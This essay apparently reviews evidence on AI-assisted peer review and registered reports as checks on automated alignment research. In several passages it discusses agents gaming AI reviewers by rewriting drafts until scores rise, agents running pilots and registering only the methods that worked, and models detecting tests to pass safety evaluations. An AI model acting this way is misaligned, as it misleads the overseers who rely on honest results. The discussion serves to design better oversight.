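AAAI asked authors and members of its programme committee to rate individual reviews on nine criteria, on a scale from −2 to 2, and received 5,834 responses. AI reviews scored higher than human ones on six criteria, with the largest differences in identifying technical errors (0.67 points) and raising points the respondent hadn't considered (0.61). On the other three, respondents thought AI reviews were more likely to overemphasise minor issues, contain technical errors, and make wrong or unhelpful suggestions. The most common complaint in the written comments was that the AI was poor at judging novelty and significance.

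The comparison probably makes the AI look somewhat better than it is. Authors supplied 65% of the responses about human reviews but only 29% of those about AI reviews, and they favoured the AI more strongly than committee members did. Authors may also resent a human reviewer who wants to reject their paper, and the AI never recommended rejection.

Committee members saw AI and human review as complementary. Of those who answered, 46.6% agreed that the AI had found concerns that a person would have struggled to catch, and 49.4% agreed that it had missed points that a person would probably have caught. These figures reflect members' opinions, and nobody checked whether the AI's concerns were correct.

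Google's Paper Assistant Tool helps authors check their papers before they submit them. One agent divides the paper into sections and decides how much computing each one needs. Other agents examine the sections in depth, and a final one merges their reports and searches the web to catch invented papers or theorems. Authors used it on about 4,500 papers before the ICML 2026 deadline. In *Retrospective on PAT x ICML 2026 AI Paper Assistant Program*, Jayaram, Cohen-Addad and colleagues report that 92.1% of the 869 authors who answered a survey would use it again, and that 73.3% found it very or mostly helpful. Google's later paper on the tool reports 90.7% for helpfulness, based on 733 responses, so the exact level of satisfaction is uncertain.

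The survey's questions about what authors did next are more informative. Among authors whose papers contained theory, 35.4% said the tool had found a significant gap that took them more than an hour to fix. Among those with experimental results, 31% said it had prompted them to run new experiments. But authors who got useful feedback may have been more likely to answer. If none of the authors who didn't answer had found such a gap, the 35.4% would fall to about 7%, assuming one response per paper and similar response rates for theory papers. Jayaram and colleagues report that only 64.8% of the ICML respondents thought the feedback was mostly or entirely factual.

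People's opinions of a review can also depend on things unrelated to its content. In *Peer Reviews of Peer Reviews* (2023), a randomised trial at NeurIPS 2022, Goldberg, Stelmakh and colleagues padded ten reviews with text that added no useful information, raising the average length from 268 words to 755. The 458 participants saw either the original or the padded version of a review, and the padded versions got higher ratings.

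An AI can easily write a long review, so a preference for length would favour AI reviews even if they contained nothing extra. AAAI's respondents did complain that the AI reviews were too long, so readers don't always reward length. But the padding trial makes ratings weak evidence that a review is accurate, and an author may be satisfied even if the tool missed the paper's worst flaw.

### Whether decisions change

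*Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial of AI advice to reviewers at ICLR 2025. The researchers randomly selected 22,467 of 44,831 reviews to receive advice from a system built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Two copies of the model drafted comments on a review, a third merged them, a fourth removed comments that were wrong or petty, and a fifth formatted the rest. The system sent advice on 18,946 of the selected reviews, at about 50 cents each, and most of the other selected reviews didn't need any.

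Of the reviewers who got advice, 26.6% revised their reviews, compared with 9.4% in the control group. The advice therefore led roughly one in six reviewers to revise when they otherwise wouldn't have. Two researchers compared old and new versions without knowing which was which and preferred the new one in 89 of 100 cases. However, this sample contained only reviews whose writers had followed most of the advice.

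The advice did not significantly change average scores. The conference accepted 32.3% of papers with at least one review selected for advice and 30.8% of papers with none, a difference that could be due to chance.

This isn't surprising, because the tool didn't look for flaws in papers. It asked reviewers to make vague criticisms more specific, pointed them to passages that answered their questions, and flagged unprofessional remarks. For example, one reviewer asked how a method performed on Llama, a family of open models. The tool pointed out that the paper already gave results for Llama 2, and the reviewer asked about Llama 3 instead. A reviewer who had missed a leak of test data would only have got advice on their other comments. ACL Rolling Review tried a similar tool in its May 2026 cycle. *Using the REVAS review assistant tool in the ARR-May cycle* warns that a review with no flags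 isn't necessarily a good one.

ICML 2026 ran a randomised trial of its two policies, a complete ban on AI and looser rules that let reviewers use it to understand papers and polish text. Kim and colleagues took papers whose authors allowed limited AI use, randomly moved 1,686 of them to the complete ban, and compared them with the 15,191 that stayed under the looser rules. The conference accepted 27.0% of the papers under the ban and 26.5% of the rest. The average scores were 3.31 and 3.32 out of 6.

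Kim and colleagues also compared reviews of the same paper, using 940 papers that had at least one reviewer randomly assigned to each policy. The average difference in scores between the policies was 0.002 points. Reviews under the looser rules were about 5.5–7% longer. Area chairs rated these reviews slightly higher in the comparison between papers, though adjusting for length halved that difference. They rated them no higher in the comparison within papers.

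These near-zero effects are those of the rules, and AI itself could have larger effects. In the anonymous survey, 91.5% of reviewers under the looser rules said they had used AI, compared with 22.5% of those under the ban. The difference between the randomised groups was much smaller according to an AI-text detector, which classified 48% of reviews under the ban and 35% of reviews under the looser rules as human-written.

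The size of the effect the trial can rule out depends on how much the looser rules increased AI use. The 95% confidence interval for the difference in scores within papers is about −0.07 to +0.07. If the looser rules led an extra 69% of reviewers to use AI (the survey estimate), AI use changed those reviewers' scores by at most about 0.1 points on average. If they led only an extra 13% to use it (the detector estimate), an average change of half a point would still fit the data (0.07 ÷ 0.13 ≈ 0.54). Both policies also prohibited the uses most likely to affect a verdict, such as asking the AI for a paper's weaknesses.

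At AAAI, where the AI did list weaknesses, 13.8% of committee members who answered said that its review had changed their evaluation, while 55.6% said that it hadn't. The AI reviews may have contained little that mattered, or the members may have ignored good advice. Even if many decisions had changed, someone would still have to check which ones were right.

### Whether anyone catches more errors

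In a separate test, AAAI's team checked whether its system could find planted weaknesses. A model made 783 alterations to papers from the previous year's conference, each meant to weaken a paper on one of the system's five criteria. Another model judged whether the AI review identified the weakness. The team compared the full system with a single request for a review.

| Kind of weakness | Found with a single request | Found by the full system |
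|---|---|---|
| Story | 35% | 67% |
| Presentation | 42% | 57% |
| Evaluations | 52% | 75% |
| Correctness | 61% | 76% |
| Significance | 26% | 45% |
| All | 43% | 64% |

Asking separate questions clearly helps, as other experiments with AI reviewers have also suggested. But some findings were lost when the system combined the reports from each stage. The significance stage caught 53% of the weaknesses in significance, while the finished reviews mentioned only 45% of them. Anyone using such a system for an important paper should therefore read the separate reports too.

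The benchmark doesn't count false alarms, so a system could score higher just by raising more objections. No human reviewers took the test.

Jayaram and colleagues tested the Paper Assistant Tool on 29 real mistakes in equations and proofs, taken from 26 mathematics and computer science papers whose authors had later corrected or retracted them. Gemini 3.1 Pro found 16 of the mistakes (55.2%) when given a single request, while the tool, running on the same model, found 26 (89.7%). In one case, Gemini accepted a false claim when given a single request, but the tool disproved it by constructing a counterexample.

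This is impressive, and real errors are a better test than planted ones. However, the sample contains only errors that somebody noticed, and these are probably easier to find than errors that nobody has noticed. The corrections were also public, so the model may have learned about some of the errors in training.

The test doesn't measure false alarms, although Jayaram and colleagues explain why they matter. Suppose a model raises ten issues each time it reads a paper and has a 10% chance of catching a critical error. Ten runs would catch it once on average, but a person would have to check about 100 issues to find it. The tool merges duplicate findings to reduce this work, but authors in both of its trials said it sometimes called a correct proof wrong.

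These tests measure what AI finds on its own, not whether a person finds more with AI than without it. The person may ignore a correct warning or spend the available time on false ones. The closest evidence comes from a large social science exercise by Brodeur and colleagues (2025), described in *LLM-Assisted Replication for Quantitative Social Science* (2026). Teams without AI, teams with AI help, and teams led by AI tried to reproduce the results of published studies and looked for errors. The teams without AI found more major errors than the teams with AI help, and the AI-led teams did worst.

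Those teams used models from 2024 or earlier, which could do far less than today's agents. The ranking may well be different now, but it shows that adding AI to a team doesn't automatically improve error checking. A repeat could deliberately include papers that earlier replicators had been unable to reproduce perfectly, without telling the evaluators which ones they were. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) did this with two of its 20 papers, in a smaller randomised study where five evaluators reproduced results with and without a GPT-5.4 agent.

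Two more conference experiments ran in 2026. For each paper, NeurIPS randomly assigned volunteer reviewers to work without AI, chat freely with a model, or use it with structured guidance. Area chairs then assessed the reviews without knowing which had involved AI. Baumann, Pei and colleagues explain in *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026) that EMNLP, a conference on language technology, showed AI reviews only to authors, after the rebuttal period, and asked them how accurate and relevant the reviews were. The survey did not affect decisions, according to the University of Texas at Austin's *Assessing the Quality of AI-Generated Peer Reviews at EMNLP 2026* (2026).

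As of early December 2026, neither conference appears to have published results. NeurIPS has the better design for measuring the effect of AI help, but area chairs may rate longer reviews higher, as raters did in the padding trial. NeurIPS also logged every exchange between reviewers and the model, so researchers could find out which of the AI's objections reached the final reviews. None of these conference trials ran the experiment a developer would most want to see, which would give people papers with known errors and randomly vary whether they had AI help.

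### Over-reliance

The ICML survey suggests that most reviewers try not to rely too much on AI. Of those who had used AI, 83.7% said they had checked its output very or extremely carefully. But 76.3% also said it had saved them time, which is harder if they check everything. One respondent admitted being sometimes "influenced by the LLM to change the final judgment".

Such reports are hard to verify, since people may not notice that an AI has influenced them. Reviewers' confidence doesn't help much either. Kim and colleagues cite a computer science experiment by Shah that found no correlation between reviewers' self-rated confidence or expertise and the quality of their reviews on objective criteria.

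Over-reliance on AI can make a group of reviewers worse even if it makes each of them better. Three independent reviewers who each find a flaw 30% of the time will together find it 66% of the time. If they all copy the verdict of the same AI, which finds the flaw 50% of the time, each reviewer's detection rate rises to 50%, but the group's falls to 50% because all three now miss the same flaws.

If the reviewers instead read the paper before consulting the AI, and keep their own objections, the group's detection rate rises to 83% (1 − 0.7³ × 0.5). This optimistically assumes that the AI's misses are independent of theirs. Trials should compare whole panels as well as individual reviewers, because copying the AI would look like an improvement if only individuals were compared.

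ICLR's *Policy on LLM use for writing reviews or meta reviews* requires reviewers who use AI to write or edit any part of a review to also submit the original assessment that they wrote themselves. If they write it before they consult the AI, the conference has a record of their independent judgement. But the rule can't prevent someone from reading an AI review first and basing their "original" assessment on it. An alignment team could enforce the order more easily by giving reviewers the AI's report only after they have submitted their own.

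An AI report can also mislead reviewers by omission. If a long report raises no objection to the metric, a reviewer may assume the metric is fine and examine something else. Jayaram and colleagues warn that reviewers may also defend the AI's mistaken objections during the rebuttal to protect their own authority. They suggest letting authors flag points that the AI appears to have invented.

### When author and reviewer use similar models

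An AI reviewer may rate a paper by a similar model too highly because the work resembles its own. There is more evidence about this bias than about shared mistakes, which were the main worry when Claude models checked one another's work in the August study.

Sharma, Joachims and Dean (2026), in *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?*, examined more than 125,000 pairs of papers and reviews from ICLR, NeurIPS and ICML. They used word choice to estimate which texts people had written with AI help. At ICLR, AI-assisted reviews gave human-written papers 0.25 points more than other reviews did, and gave AI-assisted papers 0.63 points more. The extra 0.38 points for AI-assisted papers probably reflect the papers' quality rather than favouritism. AI-assisted reviews were more generous to weak papers of every kind, and AI-assisted papers were more often weak. When Sharma and colleagues compared reviews of the same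 paper, the gap shrank to 0.10 points, a difference that could be due to chance.

Sharma and colleagues also had GPT-4o review papers by itself. It gave almost every paper a 6 or 7 out of 10, regardless of how human reviewers rated the paper. Human reviewers who used AI separated good papers from bad ones much better than GPT-4o did alone, presumably because they didn't just accept the AI's scores. GPT-4o is an old model, and current ones may use more of the scale.

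These results concern papers with AI-assisted text, so they don't show what happens when an agent also did the research. They also measure generosity, but a reviewer can give a harsh score and still miss the most serious error. Researchers could test for shared mistakes by planting the same bugs in projects run by different companies' agents, then checking whether each company's model finds fewer of the bugs in its own agents' work.

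Baumann and colleagues offer indirect evidence that AI reviewers are less independent than people. They had AI systems review 60 papers from ICLR 2026. Reviews of the same paper had an average text similarity of 0.88 when AI wrote them and 0.81 when people did. The AI reviewers also reused stock questions across papers. The phrase "how does the method handle" appeared in Claude's reviews of 21.7% of the papers, while the most common phrases in ICLR's own reviews appeared for fewer than 1%.

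The AI reviews' similar wording suggests that a second AI report adds less than a second human one. It doesn't prove that the AI reviewers share blind spots, since two accurate reviews of the same paper should resemble each other. The AI reviewers' scores also correlated at 0.49 with each other and only 0.15 with people's scores. The second figure is only slightly below the correlation between two human reviewers' first scores for an ICLR paper, which is about 0.2.

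### The argument over automating review

The main argument for AI reviewing is capacity. Jayaram and colleagues argue that people can't check research as quickly as AI helps produce it, so AI will have to do some of the checking. At AAAI's price, one AI review of each of the August study's 1,601 methods would cost less than $1,601, whereas three human reviews of each would cost about $2.2 million. Human review is also a weak standard for AI to beat, since committees often disagree and reviewers miss most planted errors.

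Jayaram and colleagues describe four increasingly independent roles that AI could take on: helping authors before they submit, helping reviewers, writing its own reviews for a human area chair to weigh, and running the whole process. For the last, they imagine an archive that accepts only papers that have survived several rounds of AI review. They acknowledge that even help for authors may remove a paper's obvious problems and leave it looking stronger than it is, so reviewers have to work harder to identify the really good papers. Bowkis and colleagues have the same worry about agents that learn to satisfy their judges.

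Baumann and colleagues argue that AI systems should not write reviews unless they preserve the variety of reviewers' opinions and resist attempts to game them, and that today's systems do neither. To test resistance to gaming, they gave a model a paper and its AI review, and asked it to rewrite the paper. The rewriting added no experiments and cost about 25 cents per paper. Across 24 combinations of prompts, rewriting models and reviewing models, it raised the AI reviewers' scores by an average of 0.45 points on a 10-point scale.

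Some of this increase may be deserved, since a clearer paper is easier to evaluate. But the changes were mostly stylistic, and the more substantial edits often added interpretations that the experiments didn't support. GPT reviewers tended to raise their scores more than Claude did. They may favour text written by GPT, or they may respond more to rewriting in general. The experiment can't separate these explanations because both rewriting models were versions of GPT. The results matter for automated alignment research because an agent could easily send its draft to an AI reviewer and revise it until the score went up, and it could probably do more than a 25-cent rewrite.

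Baumann and colleagues answer the objection that human reviewers are inconsistent too by arguing that people's errors are spread across reviewers with different expertise and partly cancel out. AI errors are correlated, so more AI reviews won't remove them, and a trick that fools one model may fool the others. This argument is good for scores but weaker for errors that hardly any human reviewer notices, such as the one Shah's team planted. An AI that catches some of those errors could be valuable even if its mistakes are highly correlated.

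The models in their experiments are also several releases old. Baumann and colleagues accept that later systems may pass both tests, but they don't think future improvements justify using a system that fails today. Even if a system passed, it would still be unclear who is accountable for its mistakes. This matters in practice at a company, where someone has to be responsible for approving a model based on the research.

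The two camps disagree less about particular tasks. Baumann and colleagues accept AI help with tasks whose results people can quickly check, such as finding references that don't exist. In alignment work, the same reasoning would support using AI to search the training data for test questions, since a person can look at the matching items, but not to decide whether a benchmark really measures deception, because checking that decision takes as much judgement as making it.

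Baumann and colleagues want conferences to test whether authors can game an AI reviewing system, and to measure its accuracy, including false alarms, before using it. They also want conferences to publish the prompts and model versions. A developer could run the gaming and accuracy tests on its own AI reviewers, using agent-written papers with known faults. Publishing the prompts would let outsiders examine the system, but it would also show agents exactly what the reviewer looks for. A developer might therefore share the prompts with outside auditors but withhold them from the agents that write the papers.

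## Registered reports: reviewing the plan before the results

In the trials of AI help, reviewers read papers that already had results. By then it is too late to repair a bad design, and a striking result may make reviewers less critical of the method. With registered reports, reviewers assess the question and method first, and the journal decides whether to publish before anyone knows the results.

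### How the format works

The journal *Cortex* launched the format in 2013, and more than 300 journals now offer it, according to *Practical routes to preregistration*. It works like this:

1. The authors submit an introduction, their hypotheses, any preliminary evidence, and a detailed plan for the experiment and the analysis.
2. Reviewers assess whether the question matters and whether the method can answer it. The plan may go back and forth until they are satisfied.
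3. If the plan passes, the journal grants "in-principle acceptance", a promise to publish the paper whatever the results, provided that the authors follow the plan.
4. The authors run the study. They need the editor's approval to change the plan, and the changes can only be minor.
5. The authors add their results and discussion, and the paper goes back to the reviewers. They check that the hypotheses haven't changed, that the authors followed the procedure, and that any unplanned analyses are sound.

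Preregistration on its own is a weaker commitment. As the computer scientist Odd Erik Gundersen explained in *AI Magazine* in 2021, researchers put their plan in a public archive before they start, but nobody reviews it. Preregistering still discourages them from changing the hypothesis to fit the data or trying analyses until one works. But no journal promises to publish a dull result, and the researchers get no advice while they can still use it.

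Either kind of plan helps only if someone compares it with the finished paper. The Transmitter's *Null and Noteworthy* describes an analysis of 92 published brain-recording studies with registered plans, some of which had been reviewed. Only 15 studies followed their plan in every detail, and on average the papers matched 60% of what the researchers had registered. Peter Clayson, who led the analysis, blames hurried reporting more than dishonesty. An AI could probably make this comparison cheaply, much as the monitors in Anthropic's August study compared each method's code with its description.

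### The evidence from psychology

*An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, 2021) compared 71 registered reports in psychology with a random sample of 152 ordinary papers that tested hypotheses. The results supported the first hypothesis in 96% of the ordinary papers and 44% of the registered reports.

The 96% is suspicious even without the comparison. If every hypothesis in those papers were true, and every study had a 90% chance of detecting the effect, only about 90% of the papers would report support. Some unsuccessful studies must have gone unpublished, or some authors must have adjusted their analyses or hypotheses.

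It is much harder to say how much of the gap the format causes. Authors may choose it to test different kinds of hypotheses, such as findings they doubt and want to recheck. Suppose that 46% of the hypotheses in registered reports are true and 80% of those in ordinary papers are, and that both kinds of paper have a 90% chance of detecting a real effect and a 5% chance of a false positive. Honest reporting would then give success rates of about 44% and 73%, so more than half of the gap would come from the choice of hypothesis. These shares are invented, but the published rates can't rule them out. Scheel and colleagues call reduced bias only a "plausible factor".

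A second study, led by Courtney Soderberg and Tim Errington, had 353 researchers assess the quality of 29 registered reports and 57 ordinary papers. Half of the ordinary papers had the same lead authors as the registered reports, and the other half were on similar topics in the same journals. Each reviewer read one paper of each kind, in random order, and rated the question and method before seeing the results. Registered reports had higher average ratings on all 19 criteria, according to the Center for Open Science's *Initial evidence that Registered Reports are associated with greater research rigor* (2021). The differences were large for the rigour of the method and analysis, and small for the novelty of the question.

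Using the same lead authors is a good way to rule out that careful people prefer the format, but an author may still save registered reports for their best-planned projects. The outcome measure was reviewers' opinions, which are a poor guide to how many errors a paper contains. Errington also works at the Center for Open Science, which promotes registered reports, but acknowledges that a randomised trial would be stronger evidence.

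There is still no such evidence. Nosek (2022), in *NSF Science of Science Proposal*, proposed a randomised trial of registered reports, and the US National Science Foundation awarded a grant under that title. *The Registered Revisions Project*, from the Center for Open Science, describes a narrower experiment supported by the same grant. When reviewers ask for new data or analyses, the experiment randomly assigns some authors to submit a plan for the extra work. If the journal approves the plan, it accepts the paper in principle. In a pilot at seven journals, 24 manuscripts had entered the trial by the end of May 2025 and five had reached a final decision. The main outcome is the time to a decision, so even the full trial will provide little evidence on whether reviewing plans prevents errors.

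SIPS's *Characterizing Research on the Uptake, Impacts, and Process of Registered Reports* (2026), a review of research on the format in psychology, still found the evidence limited. It adds that the benefits may depend on how well the plan is reviewed, which is a serious concern for a field short of reviewers.

### What machine learning has tried

Gundersen checked the twenty leading AI journals and found that none accepted registered reports, although an earlier survey had found that 81% of papers at top AI conferences were experimental. *Reproducibility in Machine Learning-Driven Research* (2023) reports that by 2023 at least one specialist journal, *ACM Transactions on Recommender Systems*, was deciding whether to accept some papers based on their research plans.

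The main trial was a workshop at NeurIPS 2020, which followed a small one in computer vision. The organisers called the format "pre-registration", but the papers were registered reports because reviewers assessed the plans. Bertinetto, Henriques and colleagues (2020), in *The pre-registration experiment*, complained that the field rewards authors for beating the best previous score and leaves others to repeat unpublished failures. They asked for papers without results and told reviewers to judge the argument and the experimental design. The proceedings, PMLR's *NeurIPS 2020 Workshop on Pre-registration in Machine Learning* (2020), contain 23 completed papers, including seven of the eight that authors had presented as talks before running the experiments.

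A year later the organisers called the pilot "successful" and said that several people had asked them to repeat it, which they did. Their announcement, Albanie, Henriques and colleagues' *The pre-registration workshop*, doesn't measure whether the papers were sounder than usual, but the pilot is good evidence that machine learning researchers can work this way if they want to. The second review was also looser than in psychology. According to the 2021 workshop's site, *Pre-registration in a nutshell*, reviewers judged whether the authors had made "a good-faith attempt" to complete the experiments. That year's workshop accepted ten proposals. In *A Two-Sided Discussion of Preregistration of NLP Research*, Søgaard, Hershcovich and de Lhoneux (2023) saw no change in the field's practice.

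Most later proposals involve preregistration without review. Hofman, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues (2023), in *Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling*, give an example of why it might help. Researchers studying how widely social media posts spread can predict whether a post will get at least ten reposts and be right almost 100% of the time, because few posts do. If they predict the number of reposts from the same data, they explain only about 35% of the variation. Someone who tries both can publish only the first result.

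Hofman and colleagues therefore suggest registering twice. Researchers specify the problem, data and measure of success before training anything, then record the chosen model before they open the test data. In *Exploring pre-registration for predictive modeling*, six PhD students tried the registration forms on a practice problem. Some struggled to decide in advance what they would normally decide along the way, but several might have overestimated their model's accuracy without the forms.

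*Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) is the proposal closest to alignment work, because it covers experiments on how models behave. Vaccaro ran 2,430 versions of one experiment to test whether language models show anchoring, where an irrelevant number pulls an estimate towards it. The effect ranged from strongly positive to strongly negative, depending on the model, the prompt, the treatment of outliers and a few other choices. A researcher could have picked three models that agreed and presented them as a robustness check. In Vaccaro's template, researchers record the exact model version, the full text of every prompt, the rule for handling refusals, and a list of the pilot runs. Tests of whether a model deceives its users depend on the same choices, so it would make sense to register those choices too.

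*Evaluation Cards* (2026), a reporting scheme for AI evaluations, asks whether the developers registered the design before they built the test. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of papers that evaluate AI, had a registered plan and lists its departures from it. But it says only that the plan was registered before the preprint, which is a weaker safeguard than registering it before seeing any data.

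AI safety researchers have been less keen. Aaron Scher's *Quick thoughts on a database for pre-registering empirical AI safety experiments* considers a registry linked to a journal that would guarantee publication. Automated researchers could learn from thousands of negative results that no person would have time to read. But Scher concludes that the idea probably isn't worth pursuing, partly because good reviewers could spend their time better, and because a registered plan could commit someone to publishing a dangerous result. The new Alignment journal's editorial board would decide whether to offer registered reports. In the comments on *An alignment journal coming soon*, one member of the team personally thought they were probably a low priority, because foundational work seemed less vulnerable to publication bias than psychology. The team member compared the idea to preregistering papers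 in numerical mathematics. This is a reasonable view of theory, but not of the experiments that agents mostly run.

### When the agent has already run the study

Reviewing the plan before the results stops an attractive result from swaying the reviewer, and an agent trained on human approval may be especially good at producing attractive results. But the agent can run a small version of the study first and register only the methods that worked. People do this too, but an agent that takes half an hour per experiment can do it hundreds of times.

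Vaccaro quotes John Horton and colleagues, who argue that it is hard to see the benefit of preregistration "when it costs $1 and 30 seconds to run an experiment". Vaccaro replies that cheap experiments make preregistration more necessary, because cost no longer discourages people from searching for a version that works. This reply is stronger if the registered study uses new data. Suppose an agent has 100 methods, of which ten work, and each test passes 80% of the methods that work and 5% of those that don't.

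| | Methods that work | Methods that don't | Share that don't work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before testing | 10 | 90 | 90% |
| After a cheap trial | 8 | 4.5 | 36% |
| After a registered test on new data | 6.4 | 0.2 | 3% |

The early search does no harm here, and it leaves people with 12 or 13 plans to review instead of 100. But nearly four of the ten good methods fail one of the tests. The second test is useful only if the agent gets one attempt at it and has never seen the data. Søgaard and colleagues illustrate the problem of reusing data with an imaginary Hippocrates, who examines ten wounded soldiers, notices a pattern, registers it as a hypothesis and then tests it on the same soldiers.

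New data also protects against lucky results, but not against every flaw. Shortcuts can carry over to similar questions, as they did in Anthropic's April study, so the registered test should use a different kind of dataset, preferably one that someone else has chosen.

A developer owns the computers its agents work on, so it can record every run, count the pilots and lock the test data until reviewers have approved the plan. A psychology journal, by contrast, has to trust authors who say they haven't looked at the data. The developer also needs its records for the second review, because a paper can appear to follow its registered plan exactly and still be wrong if a bug put test questions into the training data.

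Design flaws are the errors that early review can best fix, if reviewers notice them. The psychology studies didn't count how many flaws reviewers found in plans. Ebadian and colleagues' test showed that AI reviewers often fail to mark a plan down for design flaws.

### Weeks of review for half-hour experiments

At the 2021 workshop, authors waited 33 days between the deadline for proposals and the decision. An agent running half-hour experiments around the clock could finish 1,584 of them in that time, almost as many as all the agents in the August study ran combined. Reviewers had eight of the 33 days to write their reports, so a developer with paid reviewers could be much quicker. But even a two-day review would delay the agent by the time it needs to run 96 experiments.

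*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) suggests that software could screen research plans with little delay. The screening is meant to stop prohibited research, though, and flagging a forbidden topic is easier than telling whether a metric measures deception.

A lot of the work also has no fixed plan to review. An agent searching for a better training method chooses each experiment after seeing the last result. Gundersen thinks registered reports add nothing to this kind of exploration, which has to happen before there is a hypothesis worth registering. Vaccaro would let researchers register rules for later decisions, such as switching to harder questions if a model gets more than 90% right. This works when they can foresee the choices, but an agent's most useful idea may come from a result that nobody expected.

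For studies that take few resources to run, hiding the results from reviewers may work better than delaying the experiment. *Report from Dagstuhl Seminar 23031* (2023), from a seminar on search and recommendation systems, mainly recommends this "results-blind" review. The agent would finish the study, and reviewers would judge the question and method before seeing the results. They couldn't improve the design before the study ran or stop the agent from choosing which study to submit. But an impressive score couldn't influence their first verdict, and the agent wouldn't have to wait.

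### Alignment studies that would suit the format

Registered reports make the most sense for the few experiments that are slow or expensive, test a definite claim, and produce results that someone will act on. A final test of a safety claim before deployment is a good example. Suppose a developer wants to show that a new model attempts blackmail in fewer than one in 1,000 test scenarios. The plan would specify the model version, the scenarios, what counts as an attempt, who judges the transcripts, and what result would stop the release.

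Reviewers could then catch a test that is too small. If a model fails in one of every 1,000 independent runs, it still has a 37% chance of completing 1,000 runs without a failure (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰). The developer would need about 3,000 runs to bring that chance down to 5%. Reviewers can insist on the extra 2,000 runs much more easily before everyone has seen a clean result and the launch date is near.

They could also ask for a positive control, a case where the right answer is already known. *Registered Reports Guidelines* tells second-stage reviewers to check that such controls worked. Here the control could be a model deliberately trained to blackmail people. If the test doesn't catch that model, a clean result for the new one means very little.

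The review needn't delay the release, because reviewers can work on the plan while the developer is still training the model. If a bad result would be dangerous to publish, the developer could promise in advance to show it to outside auditors. Registered reports would not make the scenarios realistic, and a model that can detect the test could pass every run. But reviewers would at least have to consider both problems before they knew whether the results were convenient.

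Replications would also suit the format, since the hypothesis and most of the method already exist. *Challenges for assessing replicability in preclinical cancer biology* describes a large project to repeat cancer biology experiments, in which the journal *eLife* reviewed every replication plan before the work began. An outside group could replicate Anthropic's August audits in the same way. It could agree with Anthropic beforehand on which company's model would act as judge and how small an improvement would count as a failure to replicate.

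## Review procedures designed for alignment papers and safety claims

Registered reports came from psychology, but alignment researchers have also designed their own review procedures. Some are for papers, and others are for a company's argument that a model is safe. That argument matters more when someone has to decide whether to use the model.

### Forums, conferences and workshops

On LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, a related site for specialists, anyone interested can reply to new research within hours, and a few posts attract deep scrutiny. But the founders of the Alignment Journal, who compared the existing venues before starting their own, think only the most popular work reliably gets expert review. They have an interest in finding fault with the alternatives, but volunteers probably don't cover everything evenly when nobody assigns them papers.

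LessWrong also reviews older posts once a year and features the fifty or so that have held up best. The review could catch errors that early readers missed, but it comes late. For instance, the 2024 post announcing ILIAD, a conference on the theory of alignment, became eligible only at the end of 2025.

Conferences assign reviewers to every paper, and some now treat alignment as a separate subject. Language Log's *Alignment* quotes the call for a special alignment track at AAAI's 2026 conference, whose topics include modelling diverse human preferences. A separate track should make it easier to find reviewers who know the field. But the journal's founders object that conference reviewers are rushed and weakly motivated, and that conferences favour short-term gains in capability over conceptual work.

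ILIAD's organisers tried formal review after their first conference, which about 120 people attended in 2024. ILIAD (2025) reports that publishing nine papers took them more than eight months. They asked everyone who submitted a paper to review two others chosen at random, so people often judged work outside their expertise. The organisers also found it hard to apply a consistent standard. They were happy with the quality of the papers, but thought the process should take two months at most.

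Large conferences also require authors to review, but they have enough people to match papers to specialities. Alignment draws on decision theory, philosophy and machine learning, and a decision theorist may not be able to assess a paper on neural networks.

### The trial at ODYSSEY

For their second conference, ODYSSEY, in August 2025, the organisers offered reviewers $200 for a useful review and $400 for an excellent one, plus $100 for the reviewer who summarised the discussion for readers. Papers averaged 2.5 reviews at about $300 each, so reviewing a paper cost roughly $850, including the summary.

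Reviewers submitted their first reports promptly but were slower to answer the authors after the conference. They may have had less reason to hurry once they had earned their fee, or the conference may have served as a deadline. The organisers couldn't separate the two explanations. When they described the trial, they hadn't yet paid the reviewers or asked for their opinions of the scheme.

The "reviewer abstract", a summary that appears next to the paper's own abstract, may be the more useful idea. It describes what the paper does, whom it might interest and what its weaknesses are. The organisers asked for 150 to 500 words and told reviewers to describe each deficiency instead of calling the work weak. One ODYSSEY paper offers a mathematical model of how general abilities arise in AI systems, and its abstract states that these abilities emerge abruptly at a threshold size. The reviewer,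 Rif Saurous, reports the same result but adds that nothing in the model learns, that the paper doesn't explain why the change is so sudden, and that it is unclear which parameter values are reasonable.

A note like this would have helped readers of Anthropic's August study, whose shorter summary didn't mention how weak the test for lost capabilities was. But reviewers can only warn about problems they have noticed. Authors can also withdraw a paper if they can't accept the wording, so editors try to reach a compromise, which may soften some criticism. The organisers had expected arguments over the abstracts but saw very few, either because the abstracts were fair or because the reviewers wrote them cautiously.

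### The Alignment Journal

The Alignment Journal builds on these trials. Its founders proposed paying roughly $500 to $2,000 per review. In their sample schedule, a reviewer earns $100 plus $20 per page, or twice that if the review is excellent. The reviewer also earns $100 for each week the review arrives before the four-week deadline, and $300 for the reviewer abstract. A standard review of a 20-page paper, delivered a week early, would earn $600. An excellent one, delivered two weeks early with the abstract, would earn $1,500. At the $150 an hour that researchers earned in Anthropic's August study, these sums would pay for four and ten hours of work.

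This payment is generous for a journal. Biology Open pays £220 per manuscript and sets a deadline, according to The Company of Biologists' *Fast and fair peer review*. But the amount depends on the review's length, its speed and the editor's opinion of it, not on whether it was right. An editor who has missed the same flaw as the reviewer could easily call a long, confident and mistaken report excellent. Some of the people best able to judge safety work, such as staff of the UK's AI Security Institute, generally can't accept payment, so the journal would let them donate it to charity.

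The Alignment Journal will let authors and reviewers use AI freely, but under its tentative policy reviewers must disclose their use. It also expects to give reviewers a report from a specialised AI service, costing about $30 to $50 per paper, but only after they have submitted their own. This is meant to keep reviewers from all anchoring on the same report, though they could still ask a chatbot first, as they could under ICLR's similar rule.

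Before a paper goes to reviewers, the editors want an AI to look for mistakes that they can confirm by reading a paragraph or two. If the tool proves accurate, it may eventually return flawed papers directly to their authors, who could resubmit after confirming that they had considered the criticism and fixed any valid problems. Even Baumann and colleagues accept AI help with tasks that can be checked this quickly.

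MacKinlay, Murfet and colleagues (2026) announced in *The Alignment Journal* on 22 October that anyone could now submit papers. Submissions had previously been by invitation. They now call reviewer abstracts "review summaries". At about that time, the journal's homepage listed four papers under review, which together needed nine reviewers and had three. It was too early to tell whether payment attracts enough reviewers. The site also invites researchers to nominate themselves.

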